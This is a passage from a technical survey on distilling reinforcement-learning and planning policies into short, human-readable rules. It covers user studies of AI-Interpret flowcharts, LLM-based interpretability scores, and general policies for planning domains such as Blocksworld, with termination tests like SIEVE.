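Reward did not always fall steadily as trees shrank. In the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the tree earned 90% of its teacher's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 121, and 78% with 32. Anyone who stopped at 121 leaves would have concluded that small trees fail on this task. Individual landings varied widely, so chance may explain part of the drop and recovery. Storm avoids this problem by calculating results exactly, but it requires a model of the task.

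### When the cost is real

The performance lost by using a short policy has two parts. The first is the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy of that size, and it is the only part caused by the policy being short. The second is the gap between the best policy of that size and the one the method found.

In the slippery maze, the second part is zero for trees of depth 2, so the extra half a step comes entirely from limiting trees that test the robot's coordinates to that depth. A smaller tree would probably also perform worse in the consensus protocol, since two quite different tools both produced trees with hundreds of nodes when they had to stay close to the optimum. This evidence is weaker because neither tool proved that a smaller tree doesn't exist. For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the two parts can't be separated without a better search or a richer form of rule.

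Even the first part depends on the vocabulary. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove NP-hardness using an MDP whose states form a chain. In each state, a different action leads to the next one, and every other action leads to a sink. A tree with one fixed action per leaf therefore needs a leaf for every state in the chain, whatever tests it uses. With one leaf fewer, the chance of success falls from certainty to practically zero. But each action in the proof has the same number as the state where it is correct. If a rule may refer to the state's number when it names the action, the single rule "in state s, take action s" solves the whole chain.

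## Can people understand and use extracted rules?

People can use a list of rules in four ways, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An example is the faulty corridor policy from earlier, written as two rules: "in cell 60, go left; otherwise, go right".

- *Following* the rules means carrying them out oneself.
- *Predicting* the agent means knowing what it will do in a given cell.
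- *Spotting errors* means noticing that the agent will get stuck between cells 59 and 60, which requires working out where the moves lead.
- *Trusting* the agent means being willing to let it act, which is only a good thing if the agent deserves it.

Anyone can follow these two rules and use them to predict what the agent will do. A hurried reader could still miss the trap, and might trust the policy because it looks simple.

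Few researchers have tested whether people can understand and use extracted rules. Kohler and colleagues measured size and evaluation time instead of testing human readers, citing the cost of user studies.

### From a policy to a flowchart

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, tested whether people can follow rules that their algorithm, AI-Interpret, extracts from a policy. Their task is a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Twelve nodes on three levels hide rewards or penalties. The player can reveal a node by clicking on it, for a fee of one point, and then chooses a path. The game has three versions:

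- **Increasing:** the values are small on the lowest level (±2 or ±4) and large at the top (±24 or ±48).
- **Decreasing:** the large values are on the lowest level and the small ones at the top.
- **Constant:** every node hides ±5 or ±10.

The policy decides which node to reveal next and when to stop. Its states are what the player knows so far, and there are more than 16 million of them. AI-Interpret turns the optimal policy into a short formula as follows:

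1. Run the policy 64 times and record its decisions.
2. Describe each decision with 14,206 *predicates*, yes/no features such as "this node is on the highest level among the unrevealed nodes". A small grammar builds them from 41 basic ones.
3. Cluster decisions that have similar descriptions.
4. Search for a formula that is true of the policy's choices and false of worse choices in the same situations. The formula consists of alternatives joined by "or", each made of at most five predicates joined by "and".
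5. Play 100,000 simulated games with the formula, choosing at random among the clicks it permits. Accept it if it earns at least 70% of the original policy's reward. Otherwise, discard the cluster that the predicates describe worst and return to step 4.

The depth limit allows at most five predicates in the formula. Lowering it makes the formula easier to read but may leave out conditions that matter. The algorithm tries every limit from one to five and, among formulas with nearly the same reward, keeps the one with the fewest predicates. The formula must also retain a required share of the reward, which keeps it from being simplified too far. This requirement limits value loss but doesn't ensure fidelity, so the formula can ignore whole clusters of the policy's decisions.

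Discarding some of the recorded decisions made success more likely. On 12 test problems, the underlying rule-learning method found an acceptable formula in 27% of runs when it had to use all the decisions, and in 37.5% when some were discarded at random. AI-Interpret succeeded in every run and kept 87% of the optimal reward on average.

For the three versions of the game, it found these rules:

- **Increasing:** reveal top nodes until a 48 appears, then stop. This earns 39.17 points per game, compared with 39.97 for the optimal policy.
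- **Decreasing:** reveal all three nodes on the lowest level, then stop (28.47 points, compared with 30.14).
- **Constant:** reveal nodes on the lower two levels along the most promising path until a 10 appears, then reveal the two top nodes above it. Stop if the best path runs through the 10, and otherwise go back to the lower levels (7.03 points, compared with 9.33).

Skirzyński and colleagues drew each formula as a decision tree and translated its predicates into questions by hand, such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?" They improved the wording with feedback from pilot participants. People apply the resulting flowchart to one node at a time, ending at "Click it" or "Don't click it". The experiments therefore tested rules that the researchers had already edited for clarity.

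### Following the flowcharts

In three experiments, online workers played ten test games with or without a flowchart. *Click agreement* is the share of a player's clicks that were consistent with the flowchart. The score is the value of the best path the player had found, minus the fees. The table gives medians. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, is the chance that a randomly chosen player with a flowchart outscored a randomly chosen player without one, so 50% would mean no effect.

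| Version | Players without / with flowchart | Click agreement | Score as share of optimum | Flowchart user scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 78 / 79 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 83.2% → 92.1% | 66% |
| Decreasing | 70 / 76 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 75.8% → 81.1% | 55% |
| Constant | 60 / 59 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 42.9% → 66.5% | 69% |

Agreement rose significantly in all three versions, but scores rose significantly only in the increasing and constant versions. In the decreasing version, people's habit of checking the nearest rewards first already works well.

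The scores are more convincing than the agreement result. Players with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score, so the difference in agreement partly reflects what each group was trying to do. The flowchart users' scores improved even though their bonus did not depend on them.

Players often departed from the flowchart even when it was on the screen. In the increasing version, whose rule fits in one sentence, only 48% of flowchart users had an agreement above 80%. In the constant version, the median agreement was only 54%, even though players first completed a long training phase and the experimenters excluded the fifth of them who repeatedly failed a quiz.

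These figures may be somewhat too low, because the measure compares a player's number of clicks with the rule's average and counts missing clicks as errors. If it made this comparison game by game, it would have penalized a player who found a 48 at once and correctly stopped.

A fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback, which Skirzyński and colleagues regard as the conventional way to train people. The 226 players in the feedback group learned whether their first move was on the best path and, if not, which direction would have been right. They also had to wait longer after worse mistakes. Their median score across the three versions was 14.25, compared with 20.10 for the 214 flowchart users. The flowchart group stayed ahead through all ten games, but the advantage was again significant only in the increasing and constant versions.

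Feedback on the monkey's moves is a weak baseline, because players who received it had to work out for themselves which nodes were worth revealing, while the other group could read this from a flowchart. A flowchart written by an expert would have been a harder test. The four experiments show that these flowcharts helped, but they don't show that shortness was the reason, because none of them compared a short and a long set of rules for the same game.

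Even a short flowchart can be laborious to use, because a player applies it to one node at a time and may have to check several before finding one to click. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), which builds on this work, calls following the earlier descriptions "very tedious" and converts them into step-by-step instructions. People understood these more easily and performed significantly better with them when planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

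### Describing what people already do

AI-Interpret needs only examples of decisions, so the examples can also come from people. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) used a variant called Human-Interpret to describe how people play this type of game without help. Human-Interpret finds formulas that imitate recorded sequences of clicks, then translates them with a dictionary that pairs each predicate with a phrase, so nobody has to translate each formula by hand.

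Researchers had identified 79 strategies by going through such recordings by hand. Human-Interpret found four, which covered half of the relevant cases. Its descriptions were about as understandable as the ones people had written.

### Tracing a tree

Qian and colleagues tested a decision tree extracted from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty participants saw the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each. One question gave these values:

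- feature 2 = 6,187.522
- feature 4 = 765.015
- feature 12 = 6,892.513

These values fit a tree in a precursor to the study, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which used the same design with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning. Feature 12 is below the tree's threshold of 14,173, feature 4 is below 2,305 and feature 2 is below 6,695, so the answer is action 7.

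The tree that Qian and colleagues print starts with a different feature and uses much smaller thresholds, so it is unclear which tree their 50 participants used. They present the answers in charts but do not report an overall accuracy.

Even perfect accuracy would show little more than that people can compare numbers. A neural network computes the features from the screen image, and they have no known meaning, so participants could answer every question without learning whether the agent was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only one game and one tree. They also cut their printed trees to a depth of three for readability but report the performance of the full trees, so the reported scores don't apply to the trees that readers see.

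Other recent studies test rules less directly. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted the next move of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The method distils the agents' policies into decision trees, but participants read explanations in ordinary language.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that 20 participants were better at answering questions about how a team of agents coordinated when given a new type of summary of the team's behaviour than when given a separate abstract policy graph for each agent. How well people understand a policy therefore depends on whether its description shows what they need to know, as well as on its length.

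In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played the cooking game Overcooked with various agents, including one controlled by a policy tree. This tests whether the tree makes a good teammate, which doesn't require anyone to read it.

### Using a language model as the reader

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper test. One language model explains a program in ordinary language, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. The LINT score (short for "LLM-based interpretability") of a set of n programs is

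LINT = (1/n) Σ_π B(π, R(E(π))),

where E(π) is the explanation of program π, R rebuilds a program from it, and B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The explainer must avoid programming jargon and line-by-line instructions, because otherwise it could simply dictate the code. A third model checks for jargon. For each explanation, the second model makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

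Bashir and colleagues applied this to programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. They also made each program longer by adding lines that had no effect on its behaviour. Here B is the rebuilt program's fidelity to the original:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a computer | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

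This experiment tests the effect of length more directly than any of the experiments with people, because the policy stays the same while its description grows. But Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 and did not check whether the longer programs were also harder for people to understand.

A score of 0.732 means the explanation conveyed almost nothing specific to the program, because a different program picked at random from the same 20 matches 73.3% of actions.

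The score has other weaknesses. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners meant to learn from the program, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language than the program's intended readers. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, because it could learn to produce explanations that only another model can use. Stronger models may rebuild programs that people still can't follow, so scores could rise without any program becoming more readable.

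Matching behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. In one example, the rebuilt program lost the part that makes training workers the top priority. It played the same way only because, at the start of the game, the player couldn't yet afford or carry out the competing actions.

### Spotting errors and deciding whom to trust

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) shows how to measure error-spotting and trust separately, although its policies were not lists of rules. Its analysis covers 280 online participants, who chose between versions of an agent's policy and later decided whether to let the agent play or to play themselves. The first decision measures error-spotting because it has a right answer, the version with the better average result on 18 starting boards. The second measures trust. Together, the two measures can identify people who trust an agent after failing to notice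 that it has become worse.

The studies with human participants measured the following:

| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Skirzyński and colleagues, four experiments | 862 | Following |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | Following a tree to find its action; trust |
| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* | – | Predicting, from text |
| *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summary study | 20 | Understanding of coordination |
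| *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* | 20 | Playing together |
| *Assessing Policy Updates* | 280 | Spotting the worse policy; trust |

None of these studies tested whether people could find faults in extracted rules, which engineers and safety inspectors would need to do. The rule for the decreasing game would have made a good test. Players who follow it reveal all three nodes on the lowest level even if the first one hides a 48, the highest possible value. These needless clicks lower the score by about 0.7 points per game, roughly 40% of the gap between the rule and the optimal policy.

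Other faults are much harder to see, like the one in the 31-node tree for Pong that only an automated proof tool found.

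## How can one rule apply to every instance of a planning domain?

Blocksworld, a standard planning domain, has blocks stacked in towers on a table and a gripper that holds one block at a time. Suppose the goal is to clear block 3, meaning to remove everything on top of it, and block 7 is on block 3. The rule "if the gripper is empty, pick up block 7" works here. In another instance, block 7 may not exist, may be in an unrelated tower, or may be the block to clear. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the blocks makes the rule wrong even though the problem is the same.

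A rule that names specific actions also can't apply to every instance, because the available actions depend on the objects. "Lift block 7 off block 3" exists only in instances that have both blocks. An instance with b blocks has 2b² actions that name specific blocks, so five blocks give 50 and ten give 200. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) therefore defines general policies over state changes instead of actions. Rules can avoid names either by using variables or by using features that have a value in every instance, such as the number of blocks above the target.

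### Variables in place of names

The lifted decision lists that Yang and colleagues learn with PG3 use variables. In their Ferry domain, a ferry takes cars to their destinations one at a time. One rule came from a plan in which the ferry sailed from location l2 to location l8 with car c4 on board. Replacing the names with variables gives:

*If car x is on the ferry, the ferry is at z, and the goal requires x to be at a different location y, sail from z to y.*

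The rule applies whenever some choice of objects makes its conditions true. If several choices fit, the policy takes the first in a fixed order. The complete list has four rules:

1. If the ferry is carrying a car and is at the car's destination, unload it.
2. If the ferry is carrying a car, sail to the car's destination.
3. If an undelivered car is waiting where the ferry is, load it.
4. Otherwise, sail to an undelivered car.

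The conditions refer to the goal as well as the state, so the same list handles any set of destinations. Yang and colleagues learned such lists from instances with three to five cars, and the lists also solved instances with 10 to 20.

These lists can't count or follow a chain of unlimited length. "x is on y" describes direct contact, so no single condition can express that x is somewhere above the target. A lifted list can still clear a block by taking apart every tower: "if holding x, put it on the table; otherwise, lift any clear block off the block below it". But it may waste many moves on towers that don't contain the target.

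### Rules about features

Bonet and Geffner write rules in the form C ↦ E, where C is a set of conditions on the current state and E describes how features must change. A Boolean feature p is true or false, and a numerical feature n is a non-negative integer.

| | Boolean feature p | Numerical feature n |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in C | p (true), ¬p (false) | n = 0, n > 0 |
| Effects in E | p (true afterwards), ¬p (false afterwards), p? (may change or not) | n↑ (rises), n↓ (falls), n? (may change or not) |

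Any feature that E doesn't mention must keep its value. A transition from state s to state t is compatible with a rule if s meets every condition in C and the features change from s to t as E requires. The policy permits every transition that is compatible with at least one rule. The rules have no order, unlike those in a decision list. They also don't specify actions, so an agent has to check how each available action would change the features.

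A rule can test whether n is zero and require n to decrease, but it cannot test for another value, such as 3, or specify the size of the decrease. The rules are therefore the same for three blocks as for three hundred.

Two features are enough for clearing a block. H is true when the gripper is holding a block, and n is the number of blocks above the target. The policy has two rules:

- *Pick up:* {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}
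- *Put away:* {H} ↦ {¬H}

"Pick up" permits only lifting the top block from above the target, because lifting any other block leaves n unchanged. "Put away" permits placing the block anywhere except back above the target, because n must stay the same. Suppose blocks B, C and D are stacked on target A, with D at the top:

| Step | Rule | Move | H afterwards | n afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | false | 3 |
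| 1 | Pick up | Lift D | true | 2 |
| 2 | Put away | Put D on the table | false | 2 |
| 3 | Pick up | Lift C | true | 1 |
| 4 | Put away | Put C on the table | false | 1 |
| 5 | Pick up | Lift B | true | 0 |

A is now clear. Five moves is the minimum, since the gripper has to lift all three blocks and let go of the first two.

If "put away" is replaced with {H} ↦ {¬H, n?}, the policy no longer solves the instance. After lifting D, the agent may put it back on C, which returns n to 3, and repeat these two moves forever. The agent might still succeed, because the new rule also permits putting D on the table, but a policy solves an instance only if every sequence of moves it permits reaches the goal. The difference between the two rules is easy to miss because the correct one doesn't explicitly state the condition that prevents the loop.

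### Building a feature from the domain

The description of Blocksworld contains only basic facts, such as which block is directly on which. Bonet and Geffner build features from these facts with a *description logic*, a formal language for defining sets of objects. Two of its operations are enough to define n. R⁺ extends a relation R to chains of any length, and ∃R.C is the set of objects that R relates to at least one member of the set C. For the tower above:

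1. clear_g, the set of blocks that the goal requires to be clear, is {A}.
2. The relation "on" consists of the pairs (B, A), (C, B) and (D, C).
3. on⁺ adds the pairs (C, A), (D, B) and (D, A), so it means "above".
4. ∃on⁺.clear_g, the set of blocks above a block in clear_g, is {B, C, D}.

The feature n is the size of this last set, which is 3. Without the plus sign, the set would contain only B. H comes from the set of blocks in the gripper, whose size is always 0 or 1.

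The subscript g refers to the goal, so the expression doesn't need to name a particular block. If the goal in another instance is to clear block 7, the same expression counts the blocks above block 7. Description logic also partly addresses the objection that a feature can hide any amount of computation, because the length of the expression is a measure of the feature's complexity.

### Closed, safe and acyclic

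Nobody can test a policy on infinitely many instances, so showing that it solves them all requires a proof. Bonet and Geffner show that a policy solves a class of instances exactly when it meets three conditions in every instance:

- It is *closed*: in every state that it leads to and from which the goal is still ahead and achievable, it permits at least one transition.
- It is *safe*: it never leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach.
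- It is *acyclic*: it permits no infinite sequence of transitions.

If a policy is acyclic, every sequence it permits must stop. If the policy is also closed and safe, the sequence can't stop before the goal while the goal is still reachable, and it can't stop in a dead end, so it must stop at a goal. Conversely, a policy that violates any of these conditions permits a sequence that fails.

Without the "put away" rule, the clearing policy is not closed, because it gets stuck after lifting D. If that rule contains n?, the policy is not acyclic. Blocksworld has no dead ends because the gripper can undo every move. In the Spanner domain, which Yang and colleagues also use, an agent walks along a corridor collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and it can't turn back. A policy that lets the agent walk past a spanner it will need is not safe.

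Proving that a policy is closed and safe requires knowledge of the domain. The clearing policy is closed because an empty gripper can always lift the top block above the target, and a gripper holding a block can always put it on the table. Acyclicity, however, can sometimes be proved from the rules alone.

### Why the rules must halt

"Pick up" lowers n, neither rule raises it, and n can't fall below zero, so from n = 3 the agent can use "pick up" at most three times. "Put away" makes H false, and only "pick up" makes it true again. An agent that starts with an empty gripper can therefore use "put away" at most three times as well, so every permitted sequence ends within six steps.

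This argument doesn't depend on what the features mean, so the rules would still halt if H meant "the door is open" and n were the number of unread letters. This property is called *structural termination*, and it guarantees that a policy is acyclic in every instance of every domain.

*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes SIEVE, an algorithm that automates the argument. It builds a graph with a node for each combination of feature conditions, such as "H false, n > 0", and an arrow for each change that the rules allow. It then removes arrows as follows:

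1. Find a group of nodes that arrows connect in a loop.
2. Find a numerical feature that at least one arrow in the group lowers and none can raise.
3. Delete the arrows that lower it, since no run can follow them forever.
4. Repeat until no loops remain, which proves that the rules halt, or until no suitable feature is left, in which case the test fails.

The only loop in the clearing policy is between "H false, n > 0" and "H true, n > 0". "Pick up" lowers n and "put away" doesn't change it, so SIEVE deletes the "pick up" arrow and accepts the rules. If "put away" had the effect n?, it could raise n, and SIEVE would reject the rules.

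The graph has 2^f nodes for f features, so SIEVE slows down quickly as features are added, but the number of blocks does not affect its running time. Bonet and Geffner also give a faster test that ranks the features. Their example is a robot that carries balls from room A to room B with two grippers. No rule raises the number of balls in room A, so that number must eventually stop changing. After that, the number of balls in the grippers can only fall, so it must stop changing too. Once both numbers are fixed, the rules let the robot change rooms at most once more. Policies whose features can be ranked this way are called *stratified*, and they always halt.

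Both tests can reject policies that do halt. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) explains that SIEVE gives the right answer in every case only if increases and decreases can be of any size. For example, a loop that lowers n by two and then raises it by one will halt, but the tests can reject it because the rules record only the directions of the changes.

A more extreme example is Bonet and Geffner's policy for the Towers of Hanoi, which uses nine rules and four Boolean features to move a tower with any odd number of disks to another peg. It alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move with another disk. Five disks take 31 moves, but four Boolean features have only 16 combinations of values, so some combinations must recur even though the disks never return to an earlier arrangement.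 Because the policy has no numerical features, SIEVE can't show that it halts. Moving d disks takes 2^d − 1 moves, so a short policy can take exponentially long to carry out.

### What two variables cannot express

Some domains need features that this language can't define. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) explain that standard description-logic features and standard graph neural networks are both limited by the expressive power of C₂, first-order logic with two variables and counting.

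A C₂ formula can refer to objects only as x and y, but it can count them and reuse the two names. For example, "x is on some y, which is on some x that is the target" describes the second block above the target. The second x stands for a different block, and from that point the formula can no longer refer to the first one. Reusing the names can describe a chain of any fixed length. The feature on⁺ is slightly more expressive because it has no maximum length, whereas a network can follow a chain only as far as its number of rounds of messages between objects allows.

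Two variables are too few when a formula has to relate three objects at once. For example, key k opens lock l if they share a shape s, so defining this relation takes three variables. A formula with two variables can express that a key opens some lock, but it can't define which keys open which locks.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, tested the limit with a domain called Vacuum, in which one of several robots must clean a dirty spot. In some versions, each robot has its own map of which places are connected. Finding the nearest robot then means keeping track of the robot, its current place and the next place. If all the robots share a map, the formula can ignore which robot is moving. They trained a network on each version and gave it 20 problems:

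| Version | Problems solved in the fewest steps |
|---|---|
| Shared map | 20 |
| Separate maps, at most five robots | 4 |
| Separate maps, no limit on robots | 1 |

The separate maps caused the failures, since the network handled several robots perfectly when they shared a map.

A policy that can't express the right features may still reach the goal by accident. In the 2024 experiments, where agents could not revisit states, a standard network solved all 20 Vacuum problems but took 215 steps on average, compared with 9 for a network that also represents pairs of objects.

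The limit also depends on the domain's encoding. In Visitall, a robot must visit a set of cells in a grid. The standard network solved 18 of 22 problems when each cell was an object, but only 5 of 20 when the objects were row and column coordinates. With coordinates, a move between neighbouring cells involves three objects, for example one column and two rows. Adding a ready-made relation to the domain, such as "key k opens lock l", can bring a problem back within C₂. Representing every triplet of objects in the network would also work, but 50 objects form 125,000 triplets.

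Some of these networks can't even distinguish all the states that C₂ formulas can. Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn $C_2$ Features for Planning*, gives an example with two objects, a and b, and a relation q. The goal is q(a, b) and q(b, a). One state already satisfies the goal, while in the other only q(a, a) and q(b, b) hold. A C₂ formula can distinguish these states, but the type of network that Ståhlberg and colleagues use can't, because a and b receive the same messages in both. Chen trained such a network on only these two states, whose distances from the goal are 0 and 2. Its average error never fell below 1, the error it would get by predicting 1 for both.

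### Sketches: rules for subgoals

A *sketch* uses the same C ↦ E language to state subgoals and leaves a search to find the steps between them. A rule in a sketch can describe a change that takes many actions. Bonet and Geffner illustrate this with the Delivery domain, where an agent carries packages one at a time across a grid to a target cell. They use four features: H is true when the agent is holding a package, u is the number of undelivered packages, p is the distance to the nearest of them, and t is the distance to the target cell. A sketch can consist of a single rule:

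- *Deliver:* {u > 0} ↦ {u↓, H?, p?, t?}

The agent searches for any state with fewer undelivered packages, goes there and starts a new search. It uses IW(k), a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if it makes some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. If an instance has N facts, IW(k) explores at most N^k states. The *width* of a problem is roughly the smallest k for which IW(k) is sure to find a shortest solution. Problems that can be solved in one step have width 0.

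Adding rules reduces the width of the searches that remain:

| Rules | Width with one package | Width with any number of packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | unbounded |
| Pick up a package | 1 | unbounded |
| Deliver a package | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up; deliver | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up; deliver; move closer to a package; move closer to the target | 0 | 0 |

On a 5 × 5 grid with four packages, there are 130 possible facts and about 11 million states. With the "deliver" rule alone, the agent needs four searches of at most 16,900 states each. Adding "pick up" changes this to eight searches of at most 130 states each. With all four rules, the agent only has to check the next action, and the sketch is a complete policy. Bonet and Geffner prove that, in general, a set of rules is a policy that solves a class of instances exactly when it is a sketch of width 0 for that class.

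A sketch therefore compresses more loosely than a policy, with fewer rules but more computation for each problem. Its features may also be simpler. "Deliver" needs only a count of packages, while the complete policy also needs distances.

Adding rules can also make a sketch invalid. For example, "pick up a package" and "put it down" together permit an endless loop. If a sketch passes SIEVE and its width stays below a fixed bound, the agent can solve every instance in time polynomial in the instance's size.

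Neural networks can learn similar subgoals without being given rules or features. Aichmüller and Geffner (2024) trained networks to choose which state to search for next in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Delivery with N packages, the networks used N searches with IW(2), the same number the sketch "deliver" would need, and 2N searches with IW(1), the same number the sketch "pick up; deliver" would need.

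## How are general rules learned, and how far do they carry?

To learn general rules, a program needs examples of good moves from small instances and a set of conditions or features to build the rules from. Learning methods differ mainly in where the examples come from and how strongly they favour simple rules.

### Decision lists from solved problems

Khardon (1997), in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains*, fitted decision lists to problems that a planner had already solved. Each example pairs a situation with the planner's action in it. The algorithm is a variant of Rivest's method for learning decision lists:

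1. Write down every possible rule up to a set number of conditions and variables.
2. Find the rule that best fits the examples and add it to the end of the list.
3. Remove the examples that this rule covers, and return to step 2 until none are left.

Khardon's system learned a list of rules for Blocksworld from 4,800 solved instances with eight blocks. One of the rules puts x on y if the gripper is holding x, y is clear and in place, and the goal requires x to be on y. The domain description doesn't contain the condition "in place", so the system relied on a hand-written definition of it, along with three other hand-written conditions. *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages* (Martín and Geffner, 2004) reports that the learned list solved 79% of instances with eight blocks, 60% with 15 and 48% with 20. The planner that supplied the examples solved none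 of the large instances.

Martín and Geffner wanted to avoid the hand-written conditions, so they kept the algorithm but wrote the rules in a concept language, another name for the description logics that later work uses to build features. Each rule has the form C : a, which means "do action a to an object in class C". The language can define "in place" from the basic relation "on". The expression on_s = on_g picks out the blocks that are on the same block now as in the goal, and ∀on_g\*.(on_s = on_g) picks out the blocks for which this is true of every block that belongs beneath them. One learned rule uses this second expression to pick up a clear block whose destination is clear and correctly built.

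The learner chose among 721,143 candidate rules. It picked the rule with the fewest wrong answers, broke ties by the most right answers, and broke any remaining ties by the simplicity of the class. Its examples came from 50 random problems with five blocks. Each example listed all the optimal actions in a situation, so the learner didn't have to reproduce a planner's arbitrary choices among them.

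The first policy solved about 99% of problems with up to 25 blocks. Martín and Geffner then looked for five-block problems where it failed, added the situations it had got wrong to the examples, and trained again. They repeated this seven times. The table shows the share of new problems that some of the resulting policies solved.

| Size of problem | 1,086 training examples | 1,103 | 1,139 | 1,194 | 1,282 | 1,288 |
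|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 99.1% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 10 blocks | 99.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 97.2% | 91.5% | 100% |
| 15 blocks | 99.6% | 67.0% | 55.8% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 100% |
| 25 blocks | 99.0% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 100% |

The final policy also solved problems with 200 blocks, but performance did not improve steadily along the way. The policy learned from 1,103 examples fits all of them, yet it does far worse on large problems than the original policy, which gets 17 of those examples wrong. Martín and Geffner suggest that the added examples overrepresented unusual situations. The decline was also hard to detect on small problems, since a policy that solved 96.8% of five-block problems solved barely a third of those with 25 blocks.

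### Nine lists that vote

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2002), in *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs*, extended this approach to domains where actions can fail at random. They point out that a policy can choose the best action in most states and still have very little value, as with the corridor policy with one faulty cell. For example, the last rule of a learned list for Blocksworld might be "unstack any block". If no earlier rule applies, the policy may take a block off a correctly built tower, put it back and repeat this forever.

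Faulty rules usually rest on a few misleading examples, so different training samples should produce different mistakes. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained nine rule lists on random samples of the data and let them vote on each action. They trained on small problems, for example with five or six blocks, and tested on larger ones, for example with 20. Across six domains, single lists reached the goal in 42% to 93% of test problems, while voting did so in 96% to 100%. The largest gain, from 42% to 97%, was in a version of Blocksworld where a block's colour affects the chance of stacking it successfully and the agent can repaint blocks.

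Hand-written policies still did better, with a 100% success rate in every domain and shorter solutions. They could use concepts outside the learner's language. When Yoon and colleagues gave the learner two such concepts for a delivery domain, including "packages heading to the same city as a package in the selected vehicle", a single list's success rate rose from 93% to 99%, higher than that of the vote among nine lists. Better vocabulary can thus provide some of the benefit of extra lists while keeping the policy readable. They acknowledge that a vote among nine lists is hard to analyse, by hand or automatically.

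Their work also explains why it can be easier to learn a policy than a value function, which assigns each state its expected cost or reward. Suppose the goal is to clear a block, and the colours of the blocks above it affect how often actions succeed. "Pick up any clear block above the target and put it on the table" is optimal for every tower. But the expected number of steps depends on the colours in the tower, so the number of cases with different values grows exponentially. *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (Fern, Yoon and Givan, 2006) built on this idea. Policy iteration is a standard method that improves a policy in rounds. Its approximate versions usually learn a value function in each round, but Fern and colleagues learned the policy directly.

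### Letting the policy guide the planner

A program can search through possible lists of rules and test each one, instead of fitting rules to a fixed set of examples. It needs a score that shows whether an unfinished list is getting closer to one that works. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a domain called Forest, where an agent can follow a marked trail to its goal or take shortcuts across the dirt. Rocks sometimes block the trail, and the agent has to climb over them. The policy "follow the trail, and climb any rock in the way" always works.

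A list of rules that follows the trail but doesn't climb lacks only one rule. But if every trail has a rock, the list solves no problems, so counting solved problems gives it the worst possible score. Comparing its moves with a planner's solutions is no better, because the planner takes shortcuts, and even the complete policy would score badly.

PG3 uses the list to guide the planner. At each state in its search, the planner considers the ordinary next moves with their usual penalty, and also follows the list for up to 50 steps without penalty. It therefore uses the list where the list helps and chooses other moves elsewhere. The score is the number of steps in the finished plan that differ from what the list prescribes, so lower is better. On a trail with two rocks, the list that doesn't climb scores 2. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy is a table and fails on only one training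 problem, this score is exactly the number of entries that need to change.

The search starts from an empty list of rules. It adds or deletes a rule or condition, or derives a new rule from the last step where the list and the plan disagree. The learned lists solved every test problem in six domains, including Ferry. When the same search scored lists only on success, it learned nothing useful in four of those domains. Lists learned by comparison with the planner's own solutions solved 90% of problems in Ferry, where those solutions happen to follow a compact policy, but only 10% to 56% elsewhere.

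PG3's score includes no penalty for length. The lists probably stay short because the search starts from an empty list and makes small changes. In Forest, however, deriving rules from plans could produce large, overfitted lists, so Yang and colleagues turned that step off for that domain.

### Choosing moves and features together

Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, made simplicity part of the objective. Their method doesn't need a planner's solutions. It lists every reachable state and move in a few small instances, generates a pool of features from the domain's basic facts, and asks a solver to decide which moves are good and which features to use. The solver's choices must meet these constraints:

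- Every state from which the goal is still ahead and achievable has at least one good move.
- No good move leads to a dead end.
- Each state gets a number between its shortest distance to the goal and twice that distance, and every good move leads to a state with a lower number. This prevents loops.
- The selected features distinguish goal states from all others.
- If one move is good and another isn't, at least one selected feature changes differently in the two.

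The last constraint forces the good moves to follow a pattern. Among all the choices that satisfy the constraints, the solver looks for the one that minimises

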